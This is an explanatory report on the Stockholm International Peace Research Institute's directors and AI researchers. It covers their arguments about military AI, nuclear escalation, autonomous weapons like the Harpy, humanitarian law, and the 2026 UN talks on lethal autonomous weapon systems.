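# SIPRI's directors and research leaders on military AI and nuclear risk

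## Who leads SIPRI and its work on AI

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. Sweden's prime minister Tage Erlander proposed it in 1964 to mark 150 years of unbroken Swedish peace. A royal commission under the diplomat Alva Myrdal worked out the plan, and the Swedish parliament set up the institute in 1966. Most people come across SIPRI through its figures on military spending, arms transfers, arms companies and nuclear arsenals. It gathers much of its research on armaments, disarmament and security in the SIPRI Yearbook, which the director introduces with an essay.

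SIPRI has also studied the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) for about a decade. Dan Smith directed the institute for most of that time, and Karim Haggag directs it now. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist, heads its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme.

SIPRI's *Annual Review 2025* (2026) explains that the institute works from open sources. These are more useful for studying arms sales, where budgets and deliveries tend to leave public traces, than for studying military AI. Armed forces rarely publish the software inside a targeting system or a missile-warning centre, so SIPRI's researchers have to piece together how it works from official statements, company material and what experts are willing to say at workshops.

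### Mandate, decisions and money

Under SIPRI's *Statutes* (2018), the institute is a foundation that conducts research "on questions of conflict and cooperation of importance for international peace and security". The research should help people understand the conditions for resolving conflicts between states peacefully and for a stable peace.

The Swedish government appoints SIPRI's Governing Board, which has a chair and seven to nine other members. The board itself, the staff unions and the Research Staff Collegium, an assembly of SIPRI's researchers, nominate the candidates. Stefan Löfven, a former Swedish prime minister, has chaired the board since June 2022. The other members listed on SIPRI's *Governing Board* page include the arms control specialist Patricia Lewis and Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The board consults the collegium and the unions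 before appointing the director, who can serve at most two five-year terms. It also decides important questions about SIPRI's activities, organisation and finances. The director decides everything else and attends board meetings without a vote.

Under the *Rules of Procedure* (2024) set by SIPRI's board, the director steers research within the board's strategy, recruits and manages staff, raises money, is responsible for the review and publication of studies, and speaks for the institute. The director must submit a proposal to the board for new research activities and major changes to existing projects.

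Below the director, three directors of studies each run a cluster of programmes. Sibylle Bauer holds that post for armament and disarmament, the cluster that covers both AI and nuclear weapons. A director of studies must make sure that each programme has a research direction, a budget, a fundraising strategy and suitable staff. Programme directors such as Boulanin lead the programmes under the directors of studies, and the rules do not list their powers separately. They have a large say in what their teams study, but an editorial board decides what SIPRI publishes, in consultation with the director of studies. The board consists of the director, the director of communications and the managing editor. So when a SIPRI report recommends a rule on autonomous weapons, the institute's leadership has agreed to publish the argument but has not thereby adopted it.

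SIPRI had an operating income of 112.6 million Swedish kronor in 2025. The Swedish parliament's core grant provided 28.4 million, about a quarter and the same amount as in 2024. Outside funding for specific projects provided 78.9 million, or 70 per cent, up from 71.8 million the year before. SIPRI made a surplus of 1.8 million kronor in 2025 after a loss of about 6 million in 2024, but still warned in its accounts of "increasing financial challenges". Because it relies so heavily on project funding, the institute cannot study military AI for long without a funder for that work.

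### From Smith to Haggag

Smith took office on 1 September 2015 and served two five-year terms, the most the statutes allow. SIPRI (2025) announced on 5 March 2025 that Haggag would succeed him. Haggag became the tenth director on 8 September 2025 and still held the post in autumn 2026.

Before joining SIPRI, Smith directed the Peace Research Institute Oslo and then led International Alert, a peacebuilding organisation in London. Thanking Smith in 2025, Löfven credited him with broadening SIPRI's agenda to include emerging technologies, socio-economic development and environmental change.

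Haggag spent 25 years in Egypt's diplomatic corps, more than ten of them in Washington, and worked on arms control and disarmament, non-proliferation, regional security, the Arab–Israeli peace process and counterterrorism. He has also joined and convened "track-two" talks, unofficial meetings where people from opposing sides can try out ideas their governments are not ready to voice. Immediately before joining SIPRI, he taught at the American University in Cairo, where he also directed the global affairs programme. He has a master's degree in war studies from King's College London, according to SIPRI's biography page, *Karim Haggag*.

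Haggag has sat on the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters since January 2026. The board advises the secretary-general on arms limitation and disarmament, and acts as trustee of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. When António Guterres appointed Haggag, SIPRI noted that board members serve in a personal capacity.

Neither man made his career in AI. Haggag's first Yearbook essay, *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (2026), draws openly on other chapters in the volume for its account of military technology. A director's essay is therefore best read as a judgement about what research, mostly from SIPRI's programmes, means for peace and security.

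### The basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human intervention. An AI decision support system analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a human, who decides. The two differ less if that human approves suggestions in seconds without checking them. Human control means the human judgement and limits on use that keep a weapon's effects predictable, lawful and attributable to people. These limits can concern the type of target, the area, or how long the weapon operates. The relevant law is international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which includes the duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm.

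Diplomats have argued for years about lethal autonomous weapon systems in a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Many states there favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. REAIM, a series of international summits begun in The Hague in 2023, covers the wider subject of responsible AI in the military domain. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside governments.

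Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures used to warn of attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. AI could disturb stability from within these systems, for instance through an error in analysing warning data, or from outside them, by helping conventional forces find an opponent's missiles or submarines.

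### Boulanin and his colleagues

Boulanin joined SIPRI in 2014, after a doctorate in political science at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris. His early publications covered border surveillance and cyber threats to nuclear weapons. In 2016 he presented a map of autonomy in military systems to the UN experts' meeting on autonomous weapons. He later led SIPRI's main reports on human control, international law, and AI and nuclear risk. He now directs the institute's research on how to govern AI's effects on peace and security.

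Boulanin has briefed the UN Security Council on emerging technologies and presented several times to the GGE on LAWS, according to his SIPRI staff biography, *Dr Vincent Boulanin*. He has also led joint projects with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of international humanitarian law. In 2024 he became an expert for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which grew out of the REAIM process. HCSS, the research centre in The Hague that supports the commission, lists him in that role. SIPRI reported that he spoke at the third REAIM summit, hosted by Spain in February 2026, on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. That June he joined Haggag and Bauer at the launch of the SIPRI Yearbook at the Swedish parliament.

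His programme is small. In March 2026, SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence* page listed two senior researchers, Alexander Blanchard and Netta Goussac, and two researchers, Laura Bruun and Jules Palayer. Blanchard has a background in political theory and the ethics of war, and works on the control of autonomy in weapons and how organisations govern their own use of AI. Goussac wrote with Blanchard about multilateral policy for autonomous weapons in 2025, and with Boulanin about the procurement of military AI in early 2026. Bruun studies how military AI affects compliance with humanitarian law. All of them still appeared in SIPRI's publications or on partners' staff lists in the autumn of 2026.

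Responsibility for AI and nuclear weapons is more scattered, and a good part of what SIPRI publishes on AI comes from outside its AI programme. Wilfred Wan, who has directed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme since 2022, researches nuclear risk reduction and disarmament verification. Vladislav Chernavskikh works in the same programme. The EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's staff page, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, still listed him as a research assistant in September 2026, though he was first author, with Palayer, of a 2025 SIPRI paper on military AI and nuclear escalation. Fei Su led two SIPRI publications in 2025 on governing AI in the nuclear field, the first of them with Chernavskikh and Wan. Lora Saalman, an associate senior fellow, belongs to two of the three clusters. She and Su also wrote SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks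 on AI*, a November 2026 essay on that September's summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

### Is SIPRI still a peace research institute?

Jan Oberg, a peace researcher who directs the Transnational Foundation for Peace and Future Research, has attacked SIPRI in print since 2016. In *SIPRI's ongoing decay from peace to mainstream military security* (Oberg, 2025), published in April 2025, six weeks after SIPRI named Haggag its new director, he accuses the institute of dropping its mandate and taking up "military-based security issues". He would rename it the Stockholm International Military Security Institute. As evidence, he cites a home page full of weapons, a budget that he says comes mainly from NATO governments, and the choice of Haggag, a career diplomat in whose record he finds no peace research. Oberg defines peace research as the study of every kind of violence with the aim of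 reducing it, and of ways to settle conflicts with as little violence as possible.

His case on the mandate is weak. Myrdal's commission recommended that the new institute concentrate on armaments and their control, and weapons of mass destruction, the arms trade and arms control were the core of its work throughout the Cold War. The larger change since then has been towards climate, food security and governance. Oberg's case is stronger on the second half of the purpose clause, which concerns peaceful solutions, because SIPRI's best-known products are counts of weapons and money. Even so, its work in 2025 included peace operations, mediation and humanitarian action, which is evidence against the claim that it has turned wholly to military affairs.

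Oberg's complaint about money deserves more attention. Project funders supply most of SIPRI's income, and since Sweden joined NATO in 2024, the parliamentary grant also comes from a member state. Oberg does not identify a study that a funder altered or suppressed, and funders have no seat on the editorial board. But they can still influence research earlier, by choosing which questions to fund.

In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), SIPRI's Blanchard and Bruun warn that companies which advise states on military AI may gain undue influence over the rules. They argue that formal control over a decision does not guarantee that the decision is independent. The same point applies to research institutes, and SIPRI has its own contacts with companies. Representatives of Palantir and OpenAI attended its February 2025 workshop on bias in military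 AI. Inviting them is a sensible way to learn about systems that outsiders cannot inspect, but it is also a reason to ask who paid for any particular report and who took part in the discussions behind it.

Haggag raised a related worry about his field in his 2026 essay, though he was not answering Oberg. He was writing about the pressure on peace researchers everywhere as countries rearm and budgets tighten. He expects frightened governments to see peace research as a distraction from defence, or to try to subsume it under military and defence research so that its knowledge serves national security. He also rejects the call to "get back to basics", by which he means a retreat to hard security at the expense of issues such as climate and the protection of civilians.

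Haggag does not sharply separate peace research from strategic studies. Researchers in both fields have to understand deterrence, weapons and the use of force. He thinks peace research differs in its purpose, which is at least to stabilise hostile relationships and ultimately to move beyond them. Oberg judges the institute largely by what it studies and who funds it, but by Haggag's standard a study of targeting software can be peace research if the researchers want to restrain the violence they describe.

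## What the directors argue in their yearbook essays

AI is a minor theme in both directors' latest Yearbook essays. Smith gives it one short passage in sixteen pages on nuclear weapons and world order, and Haggag discusses it at several points in a longer essay on what he calls systemic disruption. The essays show which dangers each director ranks highest and how he thinks one leads to another. Their factual claims depend on the sources in the footnotes. Neither director collected data on AI, so the essays cannot show how often a warning system errs or how long an officer spends checking a suggested target.

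### Smith on speed and accident

Smith (2025), in *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, argues that the era of nuclear reductions is ending. The world had around 64,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and about 12,240 at the start of 2025. The total is still falling, but the number in military stockpiles, available for use, has begun to rise. China and India together added an estimated 108 warheads in a year, about 1 per cent of the world's military stockpile. Smith admits that this increase is small but treats it as one sign of the change. When he wrote, New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, had less than a year to run and nobody was negotiating a successor. It expired in February 2026.

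Smith expects the next arms race to be more about technology than numbers, with states competing in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans. Submarines, for example, have long carried a last-resort nuclear force because opponents could not find them, but quantum sensors might change that. A working missile shield would free its owner from the fear of retaliation, so rivals are already investing in ways around such defences. Either technology could shift the balance without anyone building a warhead, so Smith thinks arms control based largely on numbers will no longer be enough. The submarine example is the weaker of the two, since Smith says only that quantum technology "could" make submarines easier to find, and his source is an article in *Popular Mechanics*. He also warns that nobody has tested missile defences against a real long-range attack.

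AI is one component of this race. Smith sees benefits in it, but thinks that careless adoption "could significantly increase nuclear risk". He argues that AI's ability to process huge amounts of data quickly could help inspectors check whether states are keeping to an agreement. In a crisis, however, it also speeds up decisions, and he fears that a war could start through miscommunication, misunderstanding or a technical accident.

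He concentrates on accidents because he thinks no leader could rationally start a nuclear war, even when losing a conventional one. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI's press release for the following Yearbook, Matt Korda of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme warns that it is no longer safe to assume leaders in authoritarian systems will act rationally. If Korda is right, deliberate use is a danger as well as accidental use.

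Smith illustrates the danger of accident with a case from September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet air defence had shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was at his computer when the screen showed five missiles on their way from the United States. He doubted the warning because he did not fully trust the software and a nuclear strike with just five missiles made no sense to him. If he had believed it, he would have passed it up the line, and his superiors might have retaliated, though Smith adds that nobody can be certain of this. Smith asks whether future Petrovs and their superiors will have the time and opportunity to decide, and whether the emphasis on speed will leave them a place in the process.

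The story shows that warning software can fail badly and that officers can stop the error if they have reason to doubt the software. One incident cannot show how often either happens, and the Soviet system predated modern machine learning. Smith's fear about speed is justified only if armed forces use the time that software saves to act sooner. If software sorted warning data in one minute instead of five, commanders could spend the other four checking it. Acting sooner is plausible in a crisis, but Smith offers no evidence that any nuclear-armed state has planned for it.

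On AI's wider effects on nuclear risk, Smith cites *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) and a background paper by Chernavskikh (SIPRI, 2024). Chernavskikh notes that technological and logistical factors could limit or slow the adoption of AI in the nuclear domain, but Smith leaves out this qualification.

Most of Smith's remedies predate the technology. He thinks small and medium powers can achieve a good deal together on problems such as climate change, but that only the United States, Russia and China can restart nuclear reductions. He therefore suggests taking seriously Donald Trump's stated wish for an agreement with the other two, while granting that Trump may fail or may not mean it. Bargaining would be hard because the United States is unlikely to let the combined Russian and Chinese arsenals seriously outweigh its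 own, and Russia and China will probably refuse to count as a single side. Smith sees the naval treaty of 1922 as the obvious precedent. It allowed Britain and the United States about 500,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy about 200,000 each. He acknowledges that those five powers had recently been allies, but does not mention that the treaty was a numerical formula of the kind he expects to fall short. He also never explains what a treaty on software or sensors would limit.

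He also wants governments to train more diplomats in arms control and the public to understand nuclear risk again, after 35 years in which it faded from view. These changes could make small steps possible, such as hotlines, greater transparency, pledges of no first use and nuclear-weapon-free zones, though none of these deals with AI directly. A hotline would help with the misunderstandings he fears if leaders have time to use it.

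### The "doomsday scenarios" remark

Smith was blunter when he spoke to AFP about the Yearbook. In AFP's *World faces new nuclear arms race, researchers warn* (15 June 2025), he described full automation as the next step after AI that complements humans, and called it "a step that must never be taken". He said that if humanity left its prospects of avoiding nuclear war to an artificial intelligence, "we would be close to the doomsday scenarios".

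A different version soon spread, in which Smith says that "we'd be approaching true doomsday scenarios" if the launch decision is ever "fully handed over to AI". On 18 June, NDTV's *AI For Nuclear Launch Decision Is "True Doomsday Scenario"* (2025) placed it directly after a quotation that it credited to the Yearbook's introduction. The same day, Mukherjee (2025), writing for the news site NewsX, explicitly attributed the remark to the introduction.

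Smith's introduction does not contain the sentence about "true doomsday scenarios", or even the word "doomsday". The most likely source is the AFP interview. A Deccan Herald article credits AFP with the remark about full automation, then presents the doomsday sentence as something Smith added. Someone probably paraphrased the interview, and others then mistook the paraphrase for a quotation. An early draft of the essay is another possible source, because SIPRI's press release for the launch, *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), quotes a sentence from Smith about the arms race that differs from the published text. But the press release does not contain the doomsday sentence either.

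The mix-up matters because it attributes to the essay a rule that Smith proposed only in interviews. In *Risk of nuclear war grows amid new arms race* (2025), he told the German broadcaster DW that there has to be "a red line" against AI making the decision on nuclear launch. He thought probably all political and military leaders would agree. He also asked who would play Petrov's part in a world of artificial intelligence.

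His red line does not answer that question. Petrov's job was to judge a warning and pass it on, and his superiors would decide whether to retaliate. A state could keep the launch order in human hands and still have software judge warnings in Petrov's place. Its leaders would then receive a false alarm sooner, without anyone having questioned it first.

### Haggag on blurred lines and faster targeting

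Smith worried about a war that might begin by accident, while Haggag, a year later, wrote about wars already under way. Armed conflicts between states had doubled from three in 2024 to six in 2025. He saw the return of war between technologically advanced states and the weakening of America's alliances as the two main forces in world politics.

Much of the technology Haggag describes is cheap. Armed forces are fitting modern software and sensors to platforms that are sometimes more than 50 years old, and inexpensive systems now make precision strikes that once required billion-dollar aircraft or ships. More than 90 countries and 65 non-state groups operate drones. Haggag argues that drones, precision missiles and AI together blur the line between battlefield and strategic warfare, and in some cases between conventional and nuclear conflict.

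An accurate long-range missile with a conventional warhead can threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, and a government that fears losing those forces has a reason to use them early. Drones can create the same pressure. Haggag cites Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine used drones against long-range bombers deep inside Russia. He also cites the India-Pakistan and Iran conflicts, in which attackers combined drones with large missile barrages to overwhelm defences.

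These cases show that conventional attacks on nuclear forces now happen. They are weaker evidence of how likely escalation is, because none has led to nuclear use. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and SIPRI reported a year later that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Korda had warned in SIPRI's 2025 press release that the strikes, combined with disinformation from third parties, risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. AI's part in the blurring is also hard to isolate. Haggag lists AI among the technologies responsible, citing its use in finding targets and managing battles, but his examples of escalation depend on the range, accuracy and numbers of the weapons.

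Haggag is more specific about AI when he discusses civilians. He argues that decision support systems have greatly sped up the fighting, and that decisions are becoming more automated, with less human oversight. His main example is Gaza, where Israel used AI to "vastly increase the scope of its target acquisition".

Haggag calls this use well documented and cites three articles, two of them about Lavender, an Israeli decision support system. But he gives no figures for the targets it produced, the time officers spent on each or the mistakes they made. Without those figures, the example is better evidence that AI enlarged the list of targets than that it weakened human oversight, because an army that produces more targets can also employ more people to check them. Haggag does not say whether Israel did so.

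Haggag argues that technology is pushing war past old limits on the use of force while the law that should restrain it is weakening. He attributes that weakening to decades of efforts to stretch international humanitarian law so that it permits more violence, and finds that every warring party in the conflicts he surveys has violated the law. If he is right, better software or a slower approval process would not be enough to protect civilians in Gaza or elsewhere, because commanders would still be working under looser rules.

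Armed forces can also combine civilian data from mobile phones, social media and surveillance cameras with data from their own sensors, and they increasingly rely on commercial satellites and data centres. Haggag also connects AI with targeted killings and raids, citing press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Israel used AI and hacked traffic cameras to plan the killing of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. He includes Israel's 2024 pager attack on Hezbollah, which is a poor example because it depended on explosives hidden in the devices.

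### What Haggag wants researchers to study

Haggag proposes a research agenda to address these problems. He wants researchers to study how autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons behave in particular conflicts, so that mediators and governments can manage those conflicts better. He also wants them to follow the development of decision support systems to find ways to reduce the risk to civilians, and to map "escalation pathways", the routes by which a clash could spread or intensify where technologies interact, for instance when fighting on the ground draws in satellites and computer networks.

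In his arms control agenda, Haggag takes up a problem that Smith left open. He asks how negotiators could separate conventional from nuclear forces, and whether new technologies could provide new methods of verification. He suggests that treaties could limit conventional missiles by number, range, payload and type of warhead, since they share their underlying technology with nuclear missiles. Governments have so far relied mostly on export controls to restrain conventional missiles. The proposed limits would cover some of the weapons that worry him, but they apply to hardware that inspectors can count or measure, and neither director explains how states could verify a limit on targeting software.

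Smith hoped that AI would help to monitor "any agreements that are reached", but verification has become harder since he wrote, because New START's inspections and data exchanges have ended with the treaty. Haggag expects governments to know less and less about one another's arsenals and to plan for the worst. He takes some comfort from a call by the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, for new multilateral talks. In the meantime, he wants rivals to avoid or de-escalate conflict through risk reduction and confidence-building measures. He thinks any shared vision of security would be premature while mistrust is so deep.

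### How far they address autonomous weapons

The two essays differ most over where human judgement is at risk. Smith looks at the officer who receives a nuclear warning, while Haggag looks at the people who choose targets in a conventional war. Haggag does not discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications, even though a false warning there could be far deadlier than any error in Gaza. Smith describes the wars in Ukraine and Gaza at some length but does not mention the AI used in them.

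Smith and Haggag say little in these essays about regulating autonomous weapons. Smith does not mention them in his. The passage on "killer robots" in the DW article is the reporter's own background, and the red line Smith draws in that interview concerns only nuclear launch. Haggag names autonomous weapons as a subject for research and expects a transition to fully autonomous platforms on future battlefields, but he proposes no prohibition or limit on them and takes no position on the two-tier approach. SIPRI's detailed work on possible rules comes from Boulanin and his colleagues.

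## Weapon surveys and legal analysis on autonomous weapons

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2013, and four years later most governments still said they were trying to understand the technology. Boulanin's group at SIPRI first made an inventory of existing systems, then studied how people could control such weapons and what legal requirements apply. An inventory can prove that a weapon with a particular function exists, but deciding whether states should restrict it requires legal and ethical argument.

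### The 2017 survey

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, then a research assistant at SIPRI, recorded military systems with autonomous functions in 12 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. They worked from trade guides, company websites, newspapers, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and colour-coded each entry for reliability. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, all parties to the UN talks, paid for the work.

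SIPRI's researchers asked which tasks each system could perform alone, because a drone that flies itself may still need a person to fire its weapons. By April 2017 their dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 unarmed and 11 unclear. Engineers had automated movement most often, and some 277 systems could steer themselves in some way, many by following coordinates entered by an operator. At least 154 used software for some part of targeting, such as finding, tracking or ranking targets.

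Those 154 systems matter most to the debate on autonomous weapons. In 50 of them, the software advised a human who decided whether to fire. Another 24, nearly all unarmed, did surveillance and passed targets to other forces. A further 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. For the remaining 31, mostly air defence systems, it could not be determined whether the weapon could fire by itself. The dataset therefore contained between 49 and 80 weapons that could do so, a wide range for the fact a treaty would most need to establish.

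Most of the 49 weapons protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, and their crews used the automatic mode when an attack came too fast for a human to respond. The main exception was the loitering weapon, a flying munition that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it. Boulanin and Verbruggen found four operational models that could find and attack a target without human help after launch, all of them Israeli.

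The recognition software was crude. It compared a shape or signal with a stored template, and it made more false detections in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Robotic sentry guns could recognise a human but could not tell a soldier from a civilian.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* calls loitering weapons the only offensive type known to find and attack targets autonomously, but its chapter on guided missiles contradicts this. The chapter describes Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone, already in service, which searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles and needs no further instruction after launch. The dataset excludes guided munitions because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. The report also mentions loitering weapons under development in Iran, Poland and Turkey, none of which was among the 12 countries. The figure of 49 therefore does not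 show what share of the world's arsenals such weapons make up.

Open sources contain even less information about how soldiers use a weapon. Azerbaijan hit six Armenian targets with Israel's Harop loitering weapon in April 2016, reportedly with a human in control, although the Harop also has a fully autonomous mode. A manufacturer's brochure can show that both modes exist, but a researcher would need a unit's records or its soldiers' testimony to learn which mode it used on a given day.

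In 2017 the use of machine learning to recognise targets was still experimental. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper from the main campaign for a treaty, says that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, is more cautious. It cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but adds that they have not been widely used.

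### One weapon under three kinds of control

Boulanin and Verbruggen advised diplomats to examine how autonomy changes human control instead of concentrating on "full" autonomy. Boulanin examined this question in 2020 in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The study sorts control measures into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment of use, and human supervision.

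The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that attacks air defence radars, can be limited by target type and flying time. Its seeker homes in on radar emissions, so it would not target a bus or a crowd in the open. A newer version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours, but a commander could restrict it to thirty minutes.

A commander can also limit where the munition may search. Searching an empty stretch of desert with one known missile battery poses little danger to civilians, but searching a district with an airport poses more because civilian air traffic controllers also use radar. The seeker also cannot detect whether civilians are near a transmitter. If the enemy's radar is mobile, its crew might park beside a clinic in the sixth hour of the flight, long after the commander last checked the area. A shorter flight over a smaller area makes this less likely.

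The original Harpy allows no human supervision after launch, so whoever launches it has to rely entirely on limits set in advance. The Harop and the Harpy NG have a second mode, in which an operator follows the search and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. This could save the people in the clinic if the operator has a working radio link and notices them in time. An enemy with air defences worth attacking will probably try to jam the link.

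The framework helps a commander see which choices affect the outcome and how one safeguard might make up for the lack of another. It does not set a maximum flight time. A thirty-minute flight over the desert seems easy to defend and a nine-hour flight over a city very hard, but most real missions would fall between the two.

### What the law requires and who answers for violations

International humanitarian law imposes three duties on anyone planning an attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing what is feasible to spare civilians.

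Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that targeting software could not make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require. It applied distinction only by ignoring everything that did not match its template, and it could not detect civilians near a target, which is necessary for judging proportionality. A person therefore has to make the assessment before launch, and it remains sound only while the facts behind it remain true. They interpreted the law as requiring commanders to keep some form of control or oversight in most circumstances.

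SIPRI's legal studies of 2021 and 2022 went on to examine what the law already requires of people who develop and use autonomous weapons, and who is responsible for violations. Suppose the Harpy destroys the radar and kills patients in the clinic. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier intended the harm. But there may have been no violation if the commander checked the area and took every feasible precaution.

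Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because a court generally has to show what an individual knew and intended. In the Harpy case, an analyst supplied the map, an officer set the nine-hour limit, and a company wrote the software. Each may have acted reasonably on the information available. Investigators would need a record of who set each limit and what that person knew at the time. Armed forces would need to keep the same records to show that they had exercised control. Boulanin and Marta Bo, a co-author of SIPRI's legal work, wrote on the ICRC's blog about the lessons of accountability for regulation.

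Legal analysis can show what the treaties imply on a careful reading, but governments may read them differently. Their readings still differed in September 2026, when they met in Geneva to prepare for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, the United States wanted more time to clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. It also wanted to settle when states should review a weapon again after modifying it.

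### The two-tier approach and SIPRI's advice

Under the two-tier approach, states might prohibit any weapon whose effects its users cannot foresee, and permit a radar-seeking weapon like the Harpy with limits on where and how long it operates. Researchers can work out what each tier should contain without recommending that states adopt the scheme. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen endorsed neither a ban nor a treaty. They made eight recommendations about how to run the discussion, and advised diplomats to discuss autonomy in weapon systems rather than treat autonomous weapons as one general category.

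Blanchard and Goussac wrote *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which SIPRI published in September 2025. Like the 2017 survey, it does not commit SIPRI or Boulanin to a position on a treaty.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, which SIPRI published in February 2026, also contains advice that a government could follow without waiting for a treaty. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their buying procedures to put their promises on responsible AI into effect, publish what they expect of suppliers, and bring procurement into international talks. A ministry buying a loitering weapon could, for instance, insist that operators be able to cap its flying time and ask for test results from cluttered terrain. No other state could veto such a contract. But a government that wants few limits will not write them into its contracts, so procurement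 can raise standards among willing buyers but do little to restrain other governments.

Questioning a supplier also takes expertise. In a November 2026 SIPRI essay on regulatory capture, Blanchard and Bruun likewise want officials to know enough to set the terms on which companies take part in policymaking. States are under growing pressure to involve companies. The outcome document of the 2026 REAIM summit urges them to strengthen links with industry to put principles of responsible use into practice.

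SIPRI is also working with the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark to assemble best practices into a toolkit that helps people who develop and use military AI preserve human agency. *Map of Practices* (2025) comes from this project. Like better contracts, the toolkit could help before any treaty exists, but only among forces that choose to use it.

Boulanin is also concerned about civilian AI. In a report that SIPRI published in November 2025, he, Palayer and C. Ovink warn that people can misuse it for influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development. They propose responsible innovation, which puts part of the burden on developers. In June 2026, as SIPRI reported, Boulanin told a UN meeting that people could misuse AI to help produce biological and chemical weapons. Agentic AI, which he discussed at the REAIM summit that February, raises a problem similar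 to the Harpy's, because people have to set the limits before a long task begins. A software agent may be harder to confine than a munition because a munition eventually runs out of fuel.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia made the clearest case against new rules at the September meeting. It saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose the form of control. India was less categorical, supporting further talks but warning against stigmatising the technology and asking others to remember that states face different security conditions.

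The Harpy illustrates a serious argument for relying on existing law. Using it could be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a city, so the circumstances of use matter more than the type of weapon, and humanitarian law already governs use. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would also outlaw the guns that protect a ship's crew from incoming missiles. The 2017 survey supports this objection to a broad ban, since most of the self-firing weapons it identified were defensive.

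This objection is stronger against a total ban than against the two-tier approach. In 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and 19 states wanted a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was asking states to begin negotiating "a legal instrument". At the September meeting, Panama wanted a protocol that combined prohibitions with specific regulations. Such a protocol could leave ship defences unrestricted and still limit how armies use loitering weapons.

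Supporters of new law also have the stronger case when they oppose letting each state decide what control means, because all the participants endorsed humanitarian law but disagreed about what it requires of a weapon that chooses its own target. One army might let a radar-hunting weapon operate for thirty minutes and another for nine hours, and both would say they were obeying the law. Austria warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

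They have a weaker answer on verification. The Harop looks the same whether or not a human approves its attack, so inspectors could count every launcher and still not know how an army intended to use the weapon. SIPRI's researchers had this difficulty with 31 of the systems they surveyed. A treaty could give commanders, weapon reviewers and courts a common standard even if rivals could not inspect each other's software.

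### The UN talks in 2026

The previous review conference failed in December 2021. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress towards binding rules. In 2023 the convention's members asked the GGE on LAWS to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from its draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

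Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had reached consensus on 4 September 2026. According to its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the text characterises these weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had characterised the systems by their ability to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This characterisation is close to SIPRI's method of examining functions instead of machines.

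France thought the agreed text confirmed the two-tier approach. Austria was less satisfied, saying that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement and control, which the Harpy's commander would need. It also pointed out that the elements are not binding.

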